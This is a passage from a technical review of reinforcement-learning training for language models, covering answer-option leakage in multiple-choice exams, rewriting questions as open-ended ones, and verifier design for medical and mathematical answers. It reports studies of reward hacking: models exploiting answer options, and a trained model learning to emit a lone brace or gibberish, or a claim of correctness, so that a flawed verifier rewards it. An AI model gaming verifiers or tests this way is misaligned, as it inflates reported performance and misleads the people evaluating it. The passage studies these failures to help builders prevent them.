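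"None" is always the right answer to these altered questions, so a model could score 100% by always picking it. The score of MediPhi, a medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish version of the exam but fell from 63.5% to 20.1% on the English one. Lasik and colleagues attribute the rise to overfitting toward "none".

The substitution can also make the answer key wrong. Many medical questions ask for the best treatment, and when that option is removed, the second best may still be acceptable. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes the same substitution on 100 MedQA questions. A clinician checked each one, and only 68 entered the test set. In the question about the pregnant woman with a urinary infection, removing nitrofurantoin still leaves ceftriaxone, a cephalosporin, and the European urologists' guideline allows cephalosporins in pregnancy. Lasik and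 colleagues selected their questions with text-matching rules, so some of the measured drop may come from wrong keys.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, avoided the first weakness by putting "none" in every question and making it correct in one out of $k$, where $k$ is the number of options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the stem and the options. Their measure of exploitation is

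$$E = \left(A_{\text{options}} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{\text{free}}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

where the two $A$ terms are accuracy with the options and accuracy without them. The formula allows for honest guessing. A model that solves 60% of questions unaided and guesses the rest should reach 70% with four options. If it reaches 85%, $E$ is 15 points.

Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Working out an approximate answer and picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. The grading may explain some of the gap, because Raman and colleagues checked free answers by rule, and such rules reject many correct answers outside mathematics.

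Multiple-choice scores stayed close to free-answer performance when models finished reasoning before they saw the options and then had to choose one immediately. This is the cleanest of the six tests for conventional models. It works poorly for reasoning models because most of them can't answer without reasoning again after they see the options. The Qwen3 models can turn off their reasoning when choosing an option, and they exploited the options more than any conventional model did.

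Removing the options avoids that problem, but many questions don't work without them. Raman and colleagues kept 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions after discarding those that referred to their options or ended in an unfinished sentence. The *KMed-31B Technical Report (2026)*, on a medical model, also describes excluding questions that ask for an exception or the least likely option.

Eltahir and colleagues made elimination less effective while still grading by letter. They combine the options from several questions on one topic into a single list and ask the model to match each question with its answer. This doesn't hurt a model that recognizes the right answer, but one that relied on ruling out three weak distractors must now rule out other questions' correct answers too. They call the resulting drop in accuracy the elimination credit. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions,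 accuracy fell from 88.7% to 81.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 51.1% to 37.6% for the smaller Gemma 4 26B.

### Whether choices-only success is a flaw

Those results seem to conflict with the Ukrainian ones, where the strongest models gained the most from the options when the stem was hidden. With the stem visible, elimination credit was usually larger for weaker models. On QuALITY, a reading test, it ranged from 3 points for the strongest model to 24 for the weakest. This is probably because a strong model can recognize a true legal statement without the stem but rarely needs to when the stem is there. GPT-5.6 got 95.8% of the filtered questions right with the stem and 51.5% without it. The lower score shows what it could do with the options alone, but it is little evidence of how the model answers when it has the question.

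*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested whether some models rank high on benchmarks because they exploit the options. It searched existing commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions that could share the same two options but had opposite answers. A model that ignores the question can't score above 50% on such pairs, so models that owed their high rank to the options should have dropped down the ranking on this set of 820 questions. The ranking of 12 models hardly changed (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings, was 0.88 and 0.91 in two versions of the test). This is good evidence against a few models relying on the options far more than the rest, but weaker evidence about how much all of them do, because equal reliance would leave the ranking unchanged. The models are also old, from the generation of Llama 2.

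Models can also reason sensibly when they see only the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read 180 reasoning traces that three models wrote for school science items with the question hidden. Some traces were shallow, such as one that picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or guessed the missing question and answered it. Their guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when they picked the right option, and 9% when they picked a wrong one. Shallow cues were associated with wrong answers. A trace may not show what determined the answer, though these passed three standard checks.

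Studies disagree about whether reasoning makes models better at guessing the answer from the options alone. In Raman and colleagues' options-only test, the worst reasoning model beat the best conventional one. Balepur and colleagues turned reasoning on and off across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and reasoning raised options-only accuracy in only 15. Ovcharov had Sonnet 4.6 reason step by step, which raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 80.5% when it saw the question stem but had no clear effect when it saw only the options. The last two studies deserve more weight because they vary reasoning within the same model, while Raman and colleagues compare models that also differ in their training.

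### From test results to training

All the results so far come from tests of finished models. They show what a model can extract from the options, but not whether a training run would reinforce that.

The best evidence that models can learn such cues through training comes from supervised learning. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. On held-out MMLU questions it reached 39% accuracy, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, it reached 41%, compared with 23% for the same model prompted without this training. GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's extra distractors, which probably made them easier to tell apart from the original answers. The trained model also scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a commonsense set whose makers had filtered out questions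 that models could answer from the options alone. That was higher than its 87% on the unfiltered original.

These figures show that the cues exist and that a small model can learn them, but not that it would learn them when it can also see the question, as it can in reinforcement learning. The only direct comparison, by Balepur and colleagues, is preliminary. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with supervised learning and with GRPO, and GRPO improved accuracy with the question shown more than accuracy with the options alone. This is mildly reassuring, but the result comes from a single small model.

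The group-relative advantage suggests that leaky questions matter most when a model can usually, but not always, answer them from the options alone. If a model gets a question right every time this way, as Haiku did with 1,419 of the Ukrainian questions, its rollouts will mostly agree and it will learn almost nothing from the question. Haiku got another 2,434 right in five to seven of the eight trials. These would more often produce groups with both right and wrong answers, in which a rollout that recognized familiar wording gets the same reward as one that applied the law to the question.

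A builder should therefore run the hidden-stem test on the model to be trained, and then on a small classifier trained without the stems, since prompting alone can miss much of what training would find. Position bias is easier to fix. In the Ukrainian bank, the correct answer is A in 28.9% of questions and D in 21.5%, so training on unshuffled options would slightly favor choosing A. Shuffling the options before training removes that incentive.

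## Rewriting questions into a different format

Shuffling the options and writing better distractors reduce the clues a multiple-choice question contains about its answer. Deleting the options removes more clues, but it leaves many exam questions without a clear answer. People who convert an exam therefore discard some questions, reword others, and write a short reference answer for each one they keep.

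### From 192,000 exam questions to 40,000

An early model of the procedure is a medical system from December 2024. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA and worked in this order:

1. Three small models (Gemma2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) answered the questions. Those that all three got right went out, as did very short questions.
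2. Questions that ask for the incorrect option, or that have several correct options, went out too.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each remaining question with its options and key. It labeled the question as a pass, too simple, ambiguous, or impossible to reformulate.
4. GPT-4o rewrote each passing question as an open question on the same point, with one short reference answer.

About 40,000 questions, or 21%, were left. The paper doesn't break the losses down by step, so the low yield is weak evidence of how many medical questions are hard to convert. If the small models saw the answer options in step 1, that step also removed questions they solved by elimination, including some that would have been hard as open-ended questions.

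Half of the 40,000 questions went into supervised training. GPT-4o attempted each one, and whenever its answer was wrong, a prompt told it to backtrack, try a new path, check its work or correct it. GPT-4o then rewrote each successful search as continuous reasoning for the smaller model to imitate. The other half went into reinforcement learning with PPO, which gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one, and 0 for a response that skipped the reasoning. GPT-4o was also the verifier. The scores below are averages over seven sets of exam-style questions:

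| Stage | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 70.3 |
| After supervised training | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 63.9 | 73.4 |

Reinforcement learning added 4.1 points for the small model and 2.4 for the large one. These gains don't isolate the effect of the format, since no run applied reinforcement learning to the same questions with their options in place. The training data also included 4,000 unconverted questions and 5,000 non-medical ones from MMLU-Pro.

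The closest comparison comes from supervised training of the 8B model. Training on the correct options to the original questions barely changed its average over five benchmark scores (58.4 before, 58.2 after). Training on GPT-4o's written responses to the converted questions, without the reasoning, raised the average to 61.2. But these responses contain far more information than an option does, so the 3-point difference may come from GPT-4o rather than the format.

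The gain from reinforcement learning also depended on the earlier supervised stage. On the same five scores, the gain was 3.6 points after supervised training on long, self-correcting reasoning, 2.6 after training on simple reasoning, and 1.1 without either.

### Questions that need their options

Two other projects describe filters for questions that don't survive without options. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, studied image and text questions, and *MTA-Agent* (2026) describes preparing image questions for a search agent. Together with the exclusions that Chen and colleagues made, they give roughly these types:

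| Type | Example | Problem without options | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among statements | "Which of the following statements are true?" | There is nothing to judge | Ask for true or false on each statement |
| Unfinished sentence | "The letter E in the diagram represents…" | It may be unclear what kind of answer is wanted | Write a full question |
| Comparison | "This person is playing a similar sport to whom?" | The people to compare were in the options | Discard |
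| Negative question | "All of these are symptoms EXCEPT…" | Almost anything is a right answer | Discard, or use true or false |
| One of many | "Which of the following is a factor in…?" | Several answers are right, but the key has one | Use true or false, or ask for the full list |
| Best or most likely | "What is the best next step?" | The answer no longer competes only with the listed options | Keep only if one answer beats every alternative |

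The last type matters most for medicine, and the filters handle it differently. Liu, Li and colleagues' prompt rejects questions containing "best" or "most likely", treating these words as signs of subjective judgment. Chen and colleagues kept such questions when GPT-4o classified the answer as unique. The stricter rule would exclude a large share of the decisions doctors have to make. The looser one relies on GPT-4o to identify every acceptable alternative, such as cephalexin for the pregnant woman's infection.

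Even when the diagnosis is clear, options show how specific the answer should be. One of Chen and colleagues' converted questions describes a 51-year-old man with shortness of breath, an enlarged left ventricle, and an irregularly irregular heart rhythm without P waves. It asks for the most likely cause of his "cardiac condition", and the reference answer is chronic supraventricular tachycardia. But the ECG shows the classic signs of atrial fibrillation, so a model that reads it correctly may give that narrower diagnosis. The model could have recognized the broader term among the options, but without them its reward depends on whether the verifier accepts a more specific answer than the reference.

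Liu, Li and colleagues applied a strict filter to a sample of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and found that 48.9% could have their answer options removed. For MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the share was 44.1%. Raman and colleagues used looser criteria and kept 59% of MMLU-Pro. Someone who converts a mixed academic question bank by simply deleting the options can therefore expect to lose around half of the questions.

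### Choosing a rewrite for each answer type

To keep more of the questions, Liu, Li and colleagues built ReVeL, which rewrites each question according to the type of answer. It moves the units into the question if the answer is numeric, and lists accepted synonyms if the answer is a name or term. If the answer needs a sentence, a model grades it. Questions that depend on their options become lists of statements to mark true or false. In the MMLU-Pro sample, about 40% of questions became numeric, and the other three types made up about 20% each.

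The true-or-false version has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. A list of five statements has 32 possible answers, so blind guessing succeeds 3% of the time. But a question that began with one correct option still has exactly one true statement. A model that learns this during training has only five possible answers to choose from, so it can guess with 20% success and eliminate statements as before. Models don't start out assuming this. On converted MMMU-Pro questions, between 63% and 86% of the wrong answers from seven models marked more than one statement as true. Reinforcement learning would penalize marking several statements as true and could teach models to mark exactly one. Builders can prevent this by varying the number of true statements.

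### A sound rewrite and a failed one

The paper prints several of ReVeL's conversions, including a sound one of a multiple-choice question about a refrigeration cycle. The original question asks for the coefficient of performance (COP), a measure of efficiency, and the power needed for a 150 kW cooling load. Each option is a pair such as "4.87, 30.8 kW". The rewrite keeps the description but asks for the power in kilowatts and for the answer as two numbers separated by a comma, COP first. The reference answer becomes "4.87, 30.8". The task is unchanged, and a simple rule can check the answer.

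The rewrite also preserves what must be a misprint. It gives the evaporator temperature as 212°C, far hotter than the condenser, which would make refrigeration impossible. The original value was almost certainly −12°C, which fits the keyed answer. A prompt that tells the model to leave the description alone preserves its errors as well as its meaning.

One failed conversion starts with a question about a painting, "Goya created this work while," and four possible endings: in exile in England, serving as a soldier, working as court painter to the king of Spain, or studying in Rome. The rewritten question is "Goya created this work while holding what professional position?" Answering the original required working out when in his life Goya made the painting. The new version reveals that he held a position at the time, so anyone who knows that Goya was a court painter can answer without looking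 at the picture. The paper presents this conversion as a success, and a check that only tests whether the reference answer is correct would pass it.

### Checks for a changed meaning

Several projects have published prompts that would catch different parts of this problem. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of bias in medical question answering, limits what the rewriting model may touch. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) has a second model grade rewritten programming problems from 0 to 5 on several criteria. Adapted to expert questions, the useful checks are these:

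- Compare the case description before and after. Only the final question should differ, which a program can confirm.
- Look for hints and new terms. *Calibrated?* forbids any wording that wasn't in the original question, a rule that would have caught "professional position".
- List every reasonable answer without looking at the options. Liu, Li and colleagues discard a question if two answers differ in substance and not just in wording.
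- Check that the question specifies the units, the format and the level of detail. The heart case fails here.
- Show a second model both versions and ask whether they pose the same task. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* accepts a rewrite only with full marks on this point, though it tolerates a 4 for clarity and completeness.

The programming problems also have to pass tests that run code before a model grades them. Clinical and legal questions have no such test, and the model that checks a rewrite may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. If neither model recognizes cephalexin as acceptable, the list of reasonable answers will have one entry. People who know the field should read at least a sample of the rewrites that pass.

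### What conversion does to scores

Liu, Li and colleagues ran the comparison that Chen and colleagues lacked. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, with GRPO on multiple-choice questions from a dataset called ViRL, and then on ReVeL's rewrites of such questions. They also tried adding ViRL's own open questions to each set. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, in their original form and as rewritten by ReVeL:

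| Training questions | 3B, with options | 3B, rewritten | 7B, with options | 7B, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 21.3 | 43.7 | 28.5 |
| Multiple choice | 40.5 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 24.7 |
| Multiple choice and ViRL's open questions | 41.8 | 21.8 | 47.8 | 29.5 |
| Rewritten | 40.7 | 28.0 | 46.8 | 34.0 |
| Rewritten and ViRL's open questions | 40.9 | 27.2 | 46.5 | 33.0 |

Multiple-choice training made both models better with options and worse without them. Training on the rewrites gave up one point on the multiple-choice tests for the 7B model and nothing for the 3B model. On the rewritten tests, it beat multiple-choice training by 9.3 and 8.3 points. (The paper's headline figure of about six points corresponds to the gain over the untrained models.)

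Part of this advantage comes from practice with the test's format, because ReVeL rewrote both the training questions and the tests. EMMA, a set of physics and chemistry questions, is the clearest case, since half of its rewritten questions use true-or-false lists. The 3B model's score on them rose from 5.7% to 18.6%, which might be the result of learning the one-true rule. With EMMA excluded, the rewrites still raised open accuracy by 4.6 points for the 3B model and 5.0 for the 7B model compared with no training, so the benefit doesn't depend on EMMA alone. A test written by someone else would be more convincing.

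NVIDIA's comparison has the opposite arrangement, because most of its tests kept their options. Akter and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a blend of multiple-choice and open questions, then repeated the run with the options deleted:

| Training format | General reasoning (5 benchmarks) | Mathematics (2 benchmarks) | Average of all 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 50.52 | 68.50 | 55.66 |
| All open | 51.30 | 70.80 | 56.87 |

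A match between training and test formats can't explain the 0.78-point gain on general reasoning, so the gain is stronger evidence for conversion than its size suggests. But over half of the total gain comes from the two mathematics benchmarks, even though the mathematics questions in the training blend were already open. One of them, AMC23, has only 40 problems, so a single problem accounts for 2.5 points.

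Akter and colleagues kept open questions only if the answer had ten words or fewer, because their verifier compared strings. This rigid matching also hurt results on multiple-choice questions. Asking for the letter alone gave an average score of 54.50, compared with 53.30 for the letter plus the text of the option. When the text was also required, a model that picked the right letter but paraphrased the option received no reward.

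These results suggest removing the options from questions whose short answers a verifier can read, and keeping them for some of the rest. In Liu, Li and colleagues' table, adding ordinary open questions to the multiple-choice set was enough to undo the damage to accuracy on open questions. Qiu, Ting and colleagues (*Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards*, 2025) report that a mixture of the two formats also consistently improved medical question answering across model sizes. They scored the open answers with crude measures, such as word overlap with the reference, and expected the clean reward from the multiple-choice questions to keep training stable. The all-open blend did better in NVIDIA's experiment, but only after the builders had removed the open questions that were hardest to score.

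### Turning open tasks into multiple choice

Some tasks, such as writing a story or giving advice, have no reference answer to extract. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, convert these tasks into multiple-choice questions. They took about 20,000 examples from preference datasets, each with a request, a preferred response and a rejected one. Each question shows the model the request and both responses in random order, labeled A and B. The model reasons about which is better and returns a letter, and a rule compares the letter with the recorded preference. Before training, they removed questions that the model already got right more than 85% of the time.

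Trained only on these questions, the model began to write very short responses. The team therefore added a small amount of ordinary training, in which the model answers requests itself and a learned reward model scores the result. This part used 5% of a prompt set and had a weight of 0.1. The baseline used the reward model for all of its training. Scores are averages over seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and following instructions:

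| Model | Before training | Reward model only | A/B questions plus a little reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The largest gain over the baseline is 3.29 points. Nearly half of it comes from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, where the score rose from 28.78 to 39.41. When both methods used the same prompts, the gain was 1.75 points. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, reached only 33.77 with the same preference pairs, so the preference data alone doesn't explain the improvement. For the model without built-in reasoning, the gain was half a point.

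The method rewards the model for choosing the better of two responses. Training strengthens the reasoning that led to the choice, so the model's own writing improves only if that training carries over. The benchmark results suggest that some of it does, but the collapse in length shows that carry-over can't be relied on for every aspect of writing. With only two options, a random guess also has a 50% chance of being rewarded, and the recorded preference may be wrong or reflect a superficial quality such as tone.

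For the pregnant woman's message, a builder could pair a reply that asks about fever and allergies with one that prescribes immediately. A model might learn to pick the reply that asks every time and still leave those questions out when it writes its own reply.

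## Judging whether a short answer matches the reference

A verifier for short answers must recognize correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. Suppose the reference answer is "temporal arteritis" and the model writes "giant cell arteritis", another name for the same disease. Rejecting that answer would be a false negative, while accepting "migraine" would be a false positive. Rules that compare text mostly produce false negatives, and models that judge answers tend to produce more false positives.

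### How specific the answer has to be

Synonyms are the easy part, because temporal arteritis is giant cell arteritis whatever the question was. Other pairs match under one question and not under another:

| Reference answer | Model's answer | A match if the question is | Not a match if the question is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma of the lung | Squamous cell carcinoma of the lung | Which organ did the cancer start in? | What type of cancer is it? |
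| Cephalexin | A cephalosporin | Which class of antibiotic fits? | Which drug should she take? |
| Laparoscopic removal of the gallbladder | Surgical removal of the gallbladder | Does the patient need an operation? | Which surgical approach is best? |
| 1 + π | 1 + 3.14 | What is the approximate length? | What is the exact value? |

The verifier needs to see the question as well as the response and the reference answer. The prompt printed in *CURE-Med* (2026), a project on multilingual medical reasoning, gives GPT-4o only the two answers, so the judge has to infer how much detail the question called for. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, includes the question and tells its judge to accept clear synonyms but give no partial credit.

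Published prompts also differ in strictness. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) compares the next steps proposed for a patient, and its prompt lists the gallbladder pair above as equivalent. Treating the pair as equivalent suits a question about whether to operate, but it would reward a vague answer to a question about technique. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compares medical claims and rejects a match if they differ in strength in a way that matters clinically, or if one leaves out a critical condition.

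*RSIMed* (2026) scores specificity separately. Its reward gives 0.10 for naming the same disease, 0.05 for matching the reference's level of detail and 0.20 for an exact match after clean-up, with the rest going to graded quality, similarity and format. Comparing rewards within a group can make this partial credit as harsh as a yes-or-no reward. Suppose all eight rollouts are right, four in the reference's words and four using a synonym, and only the exact-match part differs. The rewards are then 1.0 and 0.8. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, so the update discourages the synonym as strongly as it would discourage a wrong diagnosis in a group where half the answers are wrong.

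### Rules and word lists

Exact match is the cheapest verifier. Chen and colleagues, who converted 40,000 medical exam questions, tested a version that looks for the reference answer anywhere in the response. They checked 200 judgments by hand:

| Verifier | Answers from the search stage | Answers from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 70.5% correct | 74.5% correct |
| GPT-4o | 96.5% correct | 94.5% correct |

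With a sample of 200, each figure is uncertain by several points, but the gap of 20 points or more is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o's score in the search stage may be slightly inflated because it was judging its own answers.

Normalization, the clean-up before the comparison, is worth getting right before trying more resource-intensive methods. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

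Comparing numbers requires unit conversion and a tolerance. A rule should treat 0.5 g and 500 mg as the same dose and probably accept 26.32 for 26.3. But a tolerance set as a percentage grows with the number. The same audit found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. An error of one is harmless in a platelet count, but in a genome position it identifies the wrong base.

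When the answers are names, a builder can store accepted synonyms with each question or use a medical vocabulary. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (Tanna and Jindal, 2026) used the Unified Medical Language System, which gives different names for one concept the same code. A program finds the codes in both answers and computes an F1 score, which balances the share of the model's concepts that are right against the share of the reference's concepts that it found. A model that names three diseases, one of them the right one, gets 0.5. This method handles brand names and old disease names without a language model as judge, but it can miss the meaning of an answer. If the reference is "nitrofurantoin", the answer "anything except nitrofurantoin" matches it because it contains the right drug and no other. Tanna and Jindal added a language model as judge to cover safety and evidence.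 For Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the combined reward raised exact-match accuracy on MedQA to 70.0%, from 68.0% with supervised training. Because the reward combined both parts, that gain doesn't show how much the vocabulary contributed.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that rules can miss 14% of right answers even in mathematics, a результат Gupta and Joshi cite. It compared the results of three rule libraries with labels from GPT-4o, using 1,000 problems from each of four training sets. The rules missed more right answers when the answers came from stronger models.

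### Models as verifiers

Using a large model as the judge takes a lot of compute because training needs so many verdicts. A run with 256 questions per step and 32 rollouts per question needs 8,192 verdicts per step. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier with only 1.5 billion parameters. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, answer questions collected from the web and judge whether each answer matched the reference, then trained the verifier on these judgments. The verifier reads the question, the reference and the model's short answer, writes out some reasoning, and ends with true or false. In a question about work, it accepts "4.9 N·m" for "4.9 J", a match that the rule-based checker rejected.

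On 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, the small verifier agreed with Gemini 78.7% of the time and the rules agreed 22.2% of the time. This comparison measures only false negatives, so a verifier that accepted everything would score 100%. The advantage was smaller in training. After 120 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro with the trained verifier and 58.1% with rules, and the differences on the other benchmarks were between 0.4 and 1.5 points.

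Chen and colleagues trained a medical verifier in a similar way. Their 8-billion-parameter model learned from 20,000 scored answers and was over 90% accurate, below GPT-4o but well above exact match.

A hybrid verifier reduces model calls by applying rules first and using a model to check only the answers the rules reject. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics runs, a hybrid with an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3% and lengthened training by about a quarter. On general science, where the rules miss more correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

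Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, compared verifiers on four benchmarks of answers labeled right or wrong. Two of them show the range:

| Verifier | SCI-VerifyBench (science) | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.7% | 70.8% |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 60.3% | 76.0% |
| xVerify-8B (trained) | 80.2% | 83.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained) | 86.2% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, standard prompt | 86.8% | 90.3% |
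| GPT-5.4-Mini with AutoVerifier | 89.9% | 92.4% |

Exact match has surprisingly high accuracy on the harder benchmark, probably because most of the answers there are wrong, and a verifier that rejects nearly everything judges those correctly. Accuracy alone can mislead, so a builder should separately measure how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

AutoVerifier, the method in the last row, is a practical way to combine rules with a judge model. It runs the current verifier on 5,000 labeled examples, groups the recurring mistakes, and drafts a rule for each group, including when the rule should abstain. A rule becomes code only if it causes no new errors on those examples. The model then judges the answers the code doesn't settle, which cut model calls by 32%. The same process could produce rules for drug brands and laboratory units in medical answers.

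### What errors do to the update

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts about the patient with arteritis. Four give the right diagnosis, two as "temporal arteritis" and two as "giant cell arteritis", and the other four are wrong. A perfect verifier would give the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Exact match accepts only the two that use the reference's wording. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so those two answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six, including two correct diagnoses, get −0.58.

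The four right answers still average +0.58 and the wrong ones −0.58, so the update favors the right diagnosis, but the gap between right and wrong answers has shrunk from 2 to 1.15. The update also trains the model to prefer the older name. If all four right answers had used the newer name, every reward would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, generalize this. If FPR is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects, the strength of the signal is

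$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

A right answer earns a reward with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so $J$ is the difference between them. Group comparison divides it by the spread of the rewards, $\sigma$, which makes the expected gap in advantage $J/\sigma$. In the arteritis group, FPR is 0 and FNR is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5/0.43, or 1.15, as above. If $p$ is the model's chance of a wrong answer and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, then in the simplest version of the theory $p$ changes at the rate

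$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Apart from the minus sign, every factor on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. When $J$ is above 0, they become rarer. At 0, the verifier is no better than chance and the model drifts. Below 0, wrong answers get more reward on average than right ones, and the model unlearns what it knew.

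Rad and colleagues tested this on Python problems by flipping verdicts at random. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the start, with eight rollouts per problem for 1,410 steps:

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
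| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at $J = 0$ is clear. Rad and colleagues also argue that a positive $J$ affects only the speed of learning and not the final result, but they stopped their runs long before the noisy ones could have caught up. By their own analysis, a KL penalty makes the final error rate depend on $J$, so with that penalty, longer training wouldn't eliminate the difference.

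In medicine, the language-model judge has a higher $J$ than exact match. If half of the answers that Chen and colleagues checked in the reinforcement-learning stage were right, GPT-4o's 94.5% accuracy corresponds to a $J$ of 0.89 and exact match's 74.5% to 0.49. In mathematics, a rule can score higher than a language model. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a rule had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, which gives a $J$ of 0.90. A language model on the same benchmark had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, which gives 0.50.

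### False positives that the model can find

The formula assumes that errors are random. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers by chance, the model can't learn to raise that rate. But if it accepts them because they share some feature, such as an opening phrase, the model can learn to produce that feature more often. If the first rollout with the feature is the only one accepted in its group, it gets an advantage of +2.65. The feature then spreads, the share of wrong answers accepted climbs toward 100%, and $J$ falls during training even though it looked fine at the start.

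A consistent false positive is more dangerous than a consistent false negative because it rewards the model for no longer trying to answer the question. The model can avoid a false negative by rewording its answer, as with "temporal arteritis", and the answer is still correct.

Huang and colleagues trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Training raised its recall (the share of right answers accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that the rules had rejected, and its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) from 0.68 to 0.73. They then used it in the hybrid setup, where the verifier rechecks answers the rules reject. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the same model fell. The model had learned to output a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. Running the rules first didn't prevent this,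 because the outputs they correctly rejected still went to the verifier.

To find such weaknesses directly, they attached 13 kinds of junk answer to 471 problems. Ma and colleagues' verifier accepted 22.1% of those that opened with a phrase claiming to be correct. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 accepted at most 1.3% in any of the six categories reported in the main results, but its mathematics version accepted up to 37.8%, so size doesn't guarantee resistance to junk answers. The small xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1%. It outputs a verdict directly, so a junk answer has no written reasoning to steer. In a full training run with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

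A model can exploit a verifier's weakness only if it finds that weakness during training. The off-the-shelf verifier in Huang and colleagues' successful hybrid accepted 23.6% of answers that were just empty symbols, yet the model being trained never exploited this. They suspect it wasn't strong enough to find the weakness, so a stronger model might.

### The same verifier in two training runs

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, judged verifiers by the models they train. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two datasets. One has mostly numeric answers. The other, their own, asks for matrices, equations and similar objects that can be written in many ways. The scores are averages over the same set of science and mathematics benchmarks:

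| Verifier during training | Mostly numeric answers | Matrices, equations and similar |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.31 | 13.31 |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| Ma and colleagues' 1.5B verifier | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (large general model) | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of verifier hardly matters when answers are numeric, but it determines whether training works when answers have many valid forms. Diagnoses and treatments also have many valid forms, which is a reason to word medical questions so that their answers are numeric where that loses nothing, and to use a strong judge for the rest.

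Training with the small verifier left the model worse than before, although the verifier had agreed with human labels on 82.74% of 168 disputed answers. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. But the precision and recall they report imply that the verifier accepted about 93% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, a $J$ of roughly 0.78. By the formula for $J$, random errors at that rate should only have slowed learning. More likely, the model found answers that the verifier wrongly accepts, like Huang and colleagues' junk answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with numeric answers, fell from 12.5% to 0.4%, as one would expect if it had learned to give such answers instead of solving the problems.

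Yet the same verifier had helped in Ma and colleagues' own experiment. That comparison lasted only 120 steps, and their reward subtracted up to 0.5 when an answer's length differed from the reference's, which reduces the reward for long gibberish. The short run, the length penalty, or the simpler answers to their questions could explain the better result.

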